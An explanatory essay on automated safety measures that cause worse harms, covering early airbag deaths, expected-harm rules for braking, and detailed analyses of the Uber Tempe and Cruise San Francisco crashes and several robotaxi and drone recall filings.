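# Automated systems that avoid one hazard and cause a worse one

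## The pattern and the terms for describing it

Driverless cars, drones, walking robots and other automated machines run software for avoiding danger. A car brakes for an obstacle, and a robot cuts its motors when a sensor fails. These actions carry their own risks. If a car brakes hard on a highway for a drifting plastic bag, the truck behind may hit the car and do far more damage than the bag could have. In this pattern, which is older than artificial intelligence, a measure against one harm causes another that its designers gave too little weight.

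### Early airbags

Frontal airbags became common in American cars in the early 1990s. By late 1996 they had saved an estimated 1,664 people, according to *The Safety Problem*, an appendix to a rulemaking by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. By then, the agency's investigators had also traced the deaths of 31 children, 19 drivers and one 98-year-old passenger to the airbags.

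The children died in fairly slow crashes. Nine were infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads close to the bag. Eighteen of the others wore no belt, so they slid toward the dashboard when the driver braked before the impact. The bag then hit them in the head or neck as it came out. NHTSA projected that if every car and light truck had passenger airbags, and neither the bags nor people's habits changed, the bags would save 714 passengers aged 13 and over each year and kill 128 children aged 12 and under.

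The usual terms for such cases come from Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The *target risk* is the risk that an action or design choice is meant to reduce, here the death of a front-seat occupant in a serious frontal crash. The *countervailing risk* is the risk that the same action or choice creates or increases, here the death of a small passenger in a crash they would probably have survived otherwise.

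Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, used the airbag to distinguish two kinds of remedy. Engineers could "depower" the bag so that it inflated less violently, which would kill fewer children and, Wiener supposed, save fewer adults. Or they could develop a "smart" bag that did better on both counts. The trade-off turned out to be milder than Wiener supposed, because much of the countervailing risk had added no protection. Medical Xpress (2006) reported a study in which first-generation bags cut the risk of death for the average front-seat occupant by 10 percent but raised it for children under six. Second-generation bags cut the average risk by 11 percent, with no significant increase for young children, and no subgroup did notably worse with them.

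Parents, as well as engineers, helped reduce the danger from airbags by moving young children to the back seat. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* reported in 2010 that the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001, in crash data from three states. By the agency's final count for the period to 2008, airbags caused more than 290 deaths in minor to moderate crashes and saved about 27,000 lives.

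### Terms

A *hazard* is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as an obstacle ahead or a stop in a live traffic lane. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, uses the word more narrowly. Its definition, as reproduced in the glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, requires a hazard to come from malfunctioning behavior. That is too narrow here, because a car that brakes for a plastic bag exactly as its engineers specified has not malfunctioned, yet the truck behind it is just as dangerous. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers such cases under "operational safety", which includes false and missed detections by a system with no fault, and distinguishes this from "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions.

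*Severity* is how bad a harm is if it happens, on a stated scale. ISO 26262 has four classes, which the software maker No Magic lists in its documentation, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for the most life-threatening ones. The classes give an order and no distances. An engineer cannot work out from them whether one S3 injury is as bad as ten S1 injuries or a thousand. *Expected harm* requires exactly that kind of number, because it is the sum, over all the possible outcomes, of probability times severity. (There are other ways to combine the two, some of which put extra weight on the worst outcomes.)

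A *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick an action in each situation. Training can produce it, or a programmer can write it. A *reward function* is the numerical score that training pushes a learning system to maximize, and a *cost function* is the same score with the sign reversed.

An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. When such a system cannot or should not continue a trip, it seeks a *minimal risk condition*. SAE (2021), the engineering association known for its levels of driving automation, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The European Commission uses nearly the same words. Despite the word "minimal," neither definition requires the lowest risk available. SAE adds in a note that the vehicle may stop in its current travel path, which on a highway is a lane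 open to moving traffic.

A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the "attainable" minimal risk condition from the "expected" one. If a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, and that is the attainable condition. But the wheels still turn and the shoulder is free, so a working driving system would have pulled over, which is the expected condition. Without this distinction, any system that can stop at all would, by definition, achieve its minimal risk condition every time.

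Regulators have started to drop the word "minimal". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. An amendment proposed for the parallel global rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, but the rules still leave open where the vehicle stops. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes stopping in lane among the possible end states. An April 2026 note from SAE, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), points out that the text requires no report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, so counts based on official reports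 will miss some of these stops.

### Three tests

Plenty of crashes involve a machine that was avoiding something. An event belongs to the pattern only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Purpose.** The system, or the people who designed it, chose the action in order to reduce the target risk.
2. **Cause.** The harm would not have followed without the action.
3. **Expectation.** The choice had a higher expected harm than some available alternative, given what the system or its designers could have known at the time. A bad result is not enough.

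The purpose test excludes a car that stops because its computer has failed. The cause test needs a baseline, and people often pick the wrong one. Wiener gives the example of workers who clean up toxic waste sites. The countervailing risk of a cleanup is only the amount by which the job is more dangerous than the work they would otherwise be doing. Likewise, a driver looking at a phone might have hit the car in front even if that car had not braked for a plastic bag. The airbag deaths meet the test fairly clearly because the crashes were so mild.

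The expectation test is the hardest to apply because an action that was reasonable when taken can turn out badly. A car that brakes for what appears to be a child and is hit from behind may have been right to brake, even if the child turns out to be a shadow. An action can also pass the test despite having a side effect. Wiener rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects" as standards for risk management, and favors making the reduction in target risk exceed the added countervailing risk by as much as possible.

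By that standard, airbags did not fail front-seat occupants as a group, but for a five-year-old in the front seat, the first-generation bag was worse than no bag. The verdict therefore depends on whose harm is counted. It also depends on the alternative, since a bag that is better than no bag may still be worse than a gentler bag, or one with an off switch for trips with a child in front. Finally, it depends on the date. NHTSA first warned parents about child seats and airbags in 1991, and its investigators confirmed the first child's death in 1993, so a design decision that was defensible in 1989 was much less so by 1994.

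### When braking pays

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a car whose sensors report something ahead that may not be there. Let *p* be the chance that the obstacle is real and *C* the severity of hitting it. Let *q* be the chance that a vehicle behind strikes the car if it brakes hard, and *R* the severity of that collision. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision ahead, and that nobody hits the car from behind if it carries on. Then:

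- the expected harm of carrying on is *p* × *C*;
- the expected harm of braking is *q* × *R*.

Braking is the better choice when *p* × *C* > *q* × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *qR*/*C*. If *C* = 100, *q* = 0.05 and *R* = 10, numbers chosen only for illustration, the threshold is 0.005, a one-in-200 chance that the obstacle is real.

| Chance the obstacle is real | Expected harm of carrying on | Expected harm of braking | Better choice | Choice if the objective omits *R* |
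|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.5 | Brake | Brake |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Carry on | Brake |

An objective that omits *R* in effect sets it to zero. The threshold then drops to zero too, so a system that follows the objective brakes for anything with the slightest chance of being real. In a thousand situations like the one in the bottom row, such a system prevents two collisions of severity 100 (200 units of harm) but causes fifty of severity 10 (500 units).

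The result in the bottom row depends on the assumed severities. If hitting the obstacle were more than 25 times as bad as being struck from behind, instead of ten times, braking would be the better choice there too. If the obstacle is a pedestrian and the rear-end collision would only dent a bumper, the formula gives a much lower threshold.

The rule needs little change if these assumptions are dropped. If braking only reduces the severity of the impact ahead, *C* becomes the size of that reduction. If the car might have been hit from behind anyway, *q* becomes the amount by which braking raises that chance. The value of *q* also varies from moment to moment. When the road behind is empty, *q* is close to zero and a car can reasonably brake for even a slight risk ahead, so a policy that ignores the traffic behind uses the wrong threshold much of the time.

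How the car brakes also matters. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), engineers tuned the automatic emergency brakes of the day to give very few false alarms, because an abrupt stop is dangerous when someone is following, and they accepted that the system would miss more obstacles. The paper proposes braking earlier and limiting how suddenly the deceleration builds up, so that a following driver is less surprised. In the terms of the rule, gentler braking lowers *q*, so the system can act on weaker evidence.

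*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives a closely related rule for warnings. It assigns one weight to a missed collision and another to a false alarm. In its example, a missed collision is ten times as bad, so an alarm is worth sounding when the chance of a collision exceeds one in eleven. The braking threshold was one in 200, with what looks like the same ten-to-one ratio. The thresholds differ because the warning formula counts every false alarm at full weight, whereas in the braking example only one stop in twenty leads to a crash. Anyone who carries a ratio over from one formula to the other without noticing this will get a threshold that is wrong by a factor of nearly twenty.

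Real emergency brakes usually have no stated *C* or *R*, but their thresholds imply a ratio. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a hand-set brake intended as a last resort behind a car's main driving software. In trials with crossing traffic, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, missing 24 percent. It also braked in 799 of 71,497 trials that called for no braking, about 1 percent. The designers deliberately kept false alarms low, reasoning that an emergency stop interrupts the planned motion and that the main software should catch most crossings first. The two error rates are not enough to judge whether that balance is right, because the answer also depends on *q* and *R*.

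### Where avoidance behavior comes from

A system can acquire a habit of braking or stopping in three ways. It may learn the habit from penalties, when the reward function subtracts points for collisions and training finds a policy that loses few points. It may copy recorded human driving, including whatever caution the drivers showed, without anyone writing down a *C* or an *R*. Or engineers may set a threshold or a fixed response by hand, often after an earlier incident. The origin determines whether to look for the mistake in the reward function, the recordings, or the engineers' reasons for the rule.

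Real crashes usually involve both learned software and rules written by engineers. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, learned perception software provided the input to those rules.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) shows the mixture on a small scale. It describes a driving-competition entry in which a simulated car learned its policy from recordings of human driving. The car kept running into slower vehicles ahead, so the team added a hand-set emergency brake. The competition gives a score of zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision. If the car is hit from behind, it is not considered at fault and only stops earning further progress. This score influenced the car through the engineers' decisions, not through training. The engineers observed that the scoring rewards cautious braking and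 warned that causing rear-end collisions would be a severe hazard on a real road.

In the first run over 150 scenes, the brake reduced the number of scenes with at-fault collisions from 35 to 12, but the number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. Part of that rise may be an artifact, since a scene that ends in a frontal crash leaves no time for a rear-end one. The team had also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, which probably makes it look more effective than it is. With the illustrative severities of 100 and 10, the drop in at-fault collisions still easily outweighs the rise in rear-end ones.

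The stops were not necessarily all good ones. An early version of the brake would have acted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it would also have acted in 29 of 46 runs where nothing went wrong, mostly because of cars parked along the curb. Hiratsuka and colleagues narrowed the strip of road that the brake monitors, but this made the brake worse at catching hazards from the side. Six of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved obstacles about two meters to the side, which entered the strip too late or not at all. A brake can lower expected harm across all its scenes and still raise it beside a row of parked cars, much as the first airbags lowered harm overall but raised it for small children in the front seat.

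## Two crash investigations: Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

In both crashes, the car was following a rule that engineers had written as a precaution. Uber's engineers made their test cars wait a second before braking hard, to prevent needless braking, and in March 2018 one of those cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Hiratsuka and colleagues had the same worry eight years later, when they tuned their simulated car to brake less for harmless things. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to get out of traffic. It was following a rule meant to keep it from sitting in a traffic lane after a crash.

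### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash from the car's logs. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m., the car was traveling at 44 mph toward a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

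The sensors picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing its mind about her, so to speak, as the log shows:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
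| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its type and past movement, and it discarded the past movement whenever the type changed. Each change of label therefore removed the woman's earlier movement across the road from the prediction. If the label was "other", the software treated her as stationary. If it was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software could assume that she would follow the lane she was in. The right label would have solved only part of the problem, because the software did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing, although it could predict a crossing if it tracked someone as a pedestrian for long enough.

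At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency. This triggered a rule that Uber called *action suppression*. The system held back hard braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began.

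The one-second period ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The software then sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. The operator had been looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### Uber's limits on braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. A deceleration of 7 m/s² slows a car by about 16 mph every second. *Jerk* is the rate at which deceleration builds up, so a low jerk limit means that the brakes come on gradually. The software was not allowed to exceed either limit. The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road.

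After the one-second suppression ended, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within those limits. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it alerted the operator and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car would therefore brake hard if avoiding someone required 6.9 m/s² of deceleration, but slow only gradually if it required 7.1 m/s².

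In the terms of the braking rule, Uber's design in effect set *C*, here the amount of severity that braking removes, to zero.

Uber told investigators that it had adopted action suppression out of concern about false alarms, which could make the car perform extreme maneuvers for no reason. The concern had some basis. In about the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed hard braking, and drivers also hit cars that are stopping normally. Cruise's 2024 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* concerns a similar problem, unexpected braking that could lead other vehicles to hit its cars from behind.

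But the risk of a false alarm is a poor reason not to soften a crash. By the time that rule applied, the software had been checking for a full second and still detected the hazard, so a false alarm was less likely than at the start of that second. The design then allowed less braking, even though the case for braking had become stronger.

Uber relied on the operator to catch the emergencies that the software did not handle. It had reason to know this protection was weak. In autumn 2017, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely reviewed the in-car video. The NTSB cites many studies showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as the system gets more reliable. The Tempe operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes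 before the crash.

The Volvo also had a factory-installed emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake hardware could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

### What earlier braking would have changed

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate, which is not the NTSB's, of how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid the collision if it had started 1.2 seconds before impact. In that time it covered about 22.3 meters (73 feet). To stop from 43.2 mph in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s². This is above Uber's limit of 7 m/s², which is why the software classed the collision as one it could not prevent.

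For a constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*, the final speed follows from *v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s² from 19.3 m/s, *v*² would have been about 373 − 312 = 61, so the car would have hit the woman at 7.8 m/s, or roughly 18 mph.

The jerk limit makes the result much worse. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but the car would have reached the woman after 1.23 seconds. The speed lost after *t* seconds is 2.5*t*², so the car would have slowed by only 3.8 m/s and hit her at roughly 35 mph.

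| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| Gentle slowing only, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops about 5 feet short |

The estimates leave out any delay in the software and the brakes. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up the five feet in the bottom row. But the car was already slowing a little for a planned right turn, and if the jerk-limited braking had added to that, the 35 mph figure would fall to about 31.

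Action suppression got most of the attention, but without it the car would still have hit the woman, and its speed would have dropped to 35 mph only if Uber had also allowed braking to soften a crash. The jerk limit added more to the impact speed than the suppression did. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 35 mph has about four-fifths of the energy of one at 39 mph, and an impact at 18 mph has about a fifth.

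Volvo's simulations found that its own emergency brake would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of 20 variations on the woman's walking speed and angle, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an obvious interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, got a similar result on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

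### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had phased out the suppression period. The software now braked as hard as its limits permitted even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and Uber had raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also kept the record of an object's past movement when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk.

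Uber brought back the second crew member and added a camera system that chimed when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. It also moved its own radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, and left Volvo's automatic braking on.

Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. That is encouraging, but it comes from a single loop driven at 25 mph, and the cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph. The company also replayed the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. The engineers had by then spent six months studying the crash, so the result mostly confirms that they had fixed the faults they knew about.

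### Does Tempe fit the pattern?

Action suppression clearly meets the *purpose* criterion, since Uber adopted it to reduce the risk from false alarms. The usual roles are reversed here, because the target risk was harm from needless braking and the countervailing risk was harm from not braking when someone was really there. A natural guess is that the same worry also led to the jerk limit and the rule against softening a crash.

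Uber's braking rules almost certainly made the impact harder, but nobody can establish that the woman would have survived without them. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. The agency listed Uber's poor safety culture and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, among the contributing factors. It also concluded that withholding the brakes when a crash was unavoidable increased the risks of testing on public roads.

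The case against Uber is strong on *expectation*, because the company knew of the danger and had easy alternatives. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom they met regularly. It could have sounded the alert at the start of the one-second check instead of the end, and allowed hard braking once the check had confirmed the hazard. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic brake partly because of a radar conflict, which turned out to be fixable within nine months.

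### A stop and a start in San Francisco

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Carnegie Mellon University safety researcher Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports and drew the lessons for safety engineering that both firms had left out of their scope.

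On the evening of October 2, 2023, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Nissan on the left. When the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She took 2.6 seconds to walk through the Cruise car's lane, while the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. She did, but she stopped in the Nissan's lane, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its hood and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact, slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph, and ran over her.

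Whether the car could have avoided this impact is disputed. Exponent calculated that it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, and doubted that a human driver could have managed it. Koopman replies that the car could physically have stopped in time. He is right, but only just, because she landed 0.78 seconds before the impact, which left the software no time to notice her. His better argument is that in the two seconds before she landed, the car had a camera view of a person being hit by a vehicle a few feet away, yet it kept its speed and then accelerated slightly. Either way, this was a failure to react rather than a precaution that backfired.

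The collision software determined the location of an impact from where it had been tracking objects just before. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car.

Cruise's rules ranked collisions by the likelihood of injury and assigned a response to each. If the software had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. This apparent side impact called for a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, with only a bike lane behind flexible posts to its right. However, the map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software still tried to reach the outermost lane.

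The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The software did not identify her while this was happening. Because her body was holding the car back, one wheel spun faster than the others, and the mismatch triggered a fault monitor that stopped the car. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the monitor had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. If the monitor had not happened to trigger, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

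The California Department of Motor Vehicles said the maneuver had likely made the woman's injuries worse. Anchorage Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged* (2023) reported that she was still in the hospital more than five weeks later.

### Why the car pulled over

A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard because other drivers may hit it and it may block an ambulance. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the driving system was designed to minimize "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, and that in many cases this meant pulling over out of traffic. The phrase covers both safety and inconvenience but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

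Koopman suspects that public pressure helped shape the design, though he offers this as something one can imagine, and neither investigation confirms it. Cruise's cars had repeatedly stalled in the streets of San Francisco, and the city had complained about blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews. In August 2023, two months before the crash, a line of stranded Cruise cars clogged streets in the North Beach neighborhood. That episode cannot have been the origin of the fault, because the recall covers software produced from October 2021 onward, but earlier complaints might have played a part.

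Koopman also criticizes the broader concept of a minimal risk condition, which the pullover was meant to achieve. He calls the term "at best, a relative statement", and this crash illustrates why. At 1.78 seconds the car was already stopped, and SAE's definition allows a stop in the lane of travel. The car then moved 20 feet, with a person underneath it, to reach another stable stop. An engineer could not tell from the definition that the first stop was better. Koopman would forbid any movement after a collision until the system knows where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who may be under the car.

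### The case for waiting

Cruise had contractors in Arizona who could connect to a car by video and audio, and they were connected within five seconds of the impact. One later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, because crashes vary so much, and sensors are so unreliable just after one, that a brief wait is worth some blocked traffic.

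The risks of waiting and moving can be compared in the same terms as the braking rule. Let *p* be the chance that someone is under or against the car, and *D* the severity of dragging them. Let *q* be the chance that another vehicle hits the car during the extra wait, and *R* the severity of that collision. Waiting is better when *p* × *D* > *q* × *R*. Suppose that dragging someone is ten times as bad as being hit from behind, and that one wait in a hundred leads to a collision. Both numbers are invented, and the second is probably too high for a few seconds on a street with a 25 mph limit. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever *p* is above one in a thousand. On a freeway, where a stopped car is in far more danger, moving might be better.

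The car pulled over without waiting for remote staff, but waiting might not have prevented the pullover. Cruise's incident team at first classed the crash as minor, and Cruise employees preparing to brief regulators said the remote staff had given it a similar label. An operator who shared that view might have approved the pullover, though one who had seen a person go onto the hood would have had good reason not to.

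### How rare is rare?

Early in the afternoon of the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall driving record.

Three weeks of simulations and searches through old driving data gave this some support. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then the state had suspended Cruise's permit, and on October 26 the company paused its whole driverless fleet. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles (recall 23E-086) and developed an update. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on October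 2.

Whether one event in 10 to 100 million miles is rare depends on how much the cars drive. If 950 cars each drove an assumed 30,000 miles a year, the event would happen once every four months to three and a half years.

The pullover rule acts only after a collision, so miles are also the wrong unit for judging it. The relevant rate is how often a pedestrian who has been hit is somewhere that makes moving the car dangerous. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the agency's investigation, draws on 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five of these involved a collision, and three people were injured. If the October crash is among the five, as it presumably is, one pedestrian collision in five ended in a dragging. Five cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, and the true rate may be much lower, but it would have to be 200 times lower to reach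 the one-in-a-thousand threshold above.

### Does San Francisco fit the pattern?

The San Francisco crash fits the pattern of avoiding one hazard and causing a worse one better than Tempe does. Cruise chose the pullover partly to reduce the risk of stopping in traffic and partly to avoid disruption, which is not a harm of the same kind. The car would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed where it was. It is uncertain how much of her injury came from the dragging and how much from the Nissan and the first impact, because the published reports do not separate them.

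Whether the pullover was the worse choice in *expectation* depends on whose knowledge counts. The software acted as if the car had been hit on the side with nobody near it, and in that situation getting out of the way is sensible. But the designers knew, or could have found out, that the sensors had a poor view of the space right in front of the car and underneath it, and that the software relied on tracks from just before the impact to tell a frontal collision from a side one. Exponent, which was working for Cruise, concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Staying still for a few seconds had lower expected harm, and the pullover had almost no benefit on this street because the car was already in the lane it was trying to reach.

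### Learned parts and written rules

Both cars used learned software, but most of what went wrong in the final seconds came from rules that engineers had written. In Tempe, engineers chose the one-second wait, the limits on deceleration and jerk, and the rule against trying to make a crash less severe. They also decided to discard an object's past movement when its label changed. The unstable labels came from perception software, which is normally learned in such systems.

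Path prediction was the clearest example of a learned component in the San Francisco crash. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict where people and vehicles would go, and it correctly predicted that the woman would leave the car's lane in time. Koopman objects that the car relied on this confident forecast to speed up toward a person in a crosswalk, which left it less time to react when things went wrong. He points to a California law that requires drivers to slow down in that situation. The planning software compared the woman's path and the Nissan's path with the car's own but never with each other, so it missed a collision that had been visible in the predictions for almost two seconds.

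After the impact, the car followed a table of responses that engineers had drawn up. The table treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the response did not depend on recognizing the woman as a person. This caution did not help because the software had the location wrong.

Uber's one-second wait before braking and Cruise's pullover rule were programmed, not learned from a badly weighted reward function. Better learned perception might have prevented both crashes, but retraining would not have changed either rule, so the companies had to change the rules directly.

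### The limits of a single case

Investigators with full logs can establish how a crash happened, with events timed to within hundredths of a second. They can also rule out other explanations. Exponent, for example, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Others may also use the investigators' figures for purposes the investigators did not have in mind, such as the speeds used in the braking estimates above.

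The quality of a crash account depends on who holds the data. The NTSB is independent, but it relied on simulations from Uber and Volvo. Exponent worked for Cruise, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favorably as possible. Early filings can be worse, and Luu's timeline shows that Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA left out both the pullover and the dragging. Anyone relying on those reports would have blamed the Nissan's driver for the crash.

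A single case can't show whether a rule does more harm than good overall. Investigations follow injuries, so they leave out the times when action suppression prevented a needless emergency stop or a pullover moved a damaged car out of a truck's way. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the night of the crash. To judge the one-second wait, one would need to know how many needless emergency stops it prevented on those trips, and how many of those stops would have caused a rear-end collision. For Cruise, one would need to know how many pullovers went well. Cruise has since ceased operations, so its cars will produce no more data on this.

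## Recall filings and incident reports on robotaxis, drones and walking robots

The Tempe and San Francisco crashes got full investigations because one woman died and another suffered serious injuries. Most incidents leave only a few pages of public record, often written by the manufacturer. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA under Part 573 of the federal rules, and that report starts a recall. For a robotaxi, the recall is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before filing. NHTSA's Standing General Order also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The NTSB publishes short reports on aircraft accidents, including those involving delivery drones, which count as aircraft.

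These records give little detail about causes, but they include incidents that hurt nobody, which rarely get a full investigation. The cases here vary a good deal in how well they fit the pattern:

| Date | Machine | Hazard it was avoiding | What happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Two Zoox test cars | A nearby cyclist; a collision that the software wrongly expected | Motorcycles hit the braking cars from behind | Software update |
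| May 2024 | Waymo robotaxi | None stated | Hit a utility pole while pulling over | Software and map updates |
| December 2024 | Two Amazon drones | None; the software registered a landing | Motors stopped about 200 feet up | Changes to altitude sensing |
| February 2025 | Amazon drone | Another drone overhead | Descended onto a cart and crashed | None in the NTSB report |
| August to December 2025 | Zoox vehicles | Blocking cross traffic, in some cases | Crossed lane lines, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic | Software updates |
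| October 2025 | Two Teslas | Unknown | Stopped in freeway lanes; both drivers died | None known |

### A pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi pulled over at low speed in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car and hurt nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for this kind of collision:

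1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The damage score is a rare public example of a severity value inside a working robotaxi. Waymo did not explain how the perception system produces the score, whether through training or from a table that engineers wrote, or whose damage it measures. It probably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the car can drive over a plastic bag without braking. If so, the score is partly a precaution against unneeded braking, and the pole is a case where that precaution went wrong. The pullover is weaker evidence for the pattern,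 since Waymo gave no reason for it and robotaxis also pull over to pick people up.

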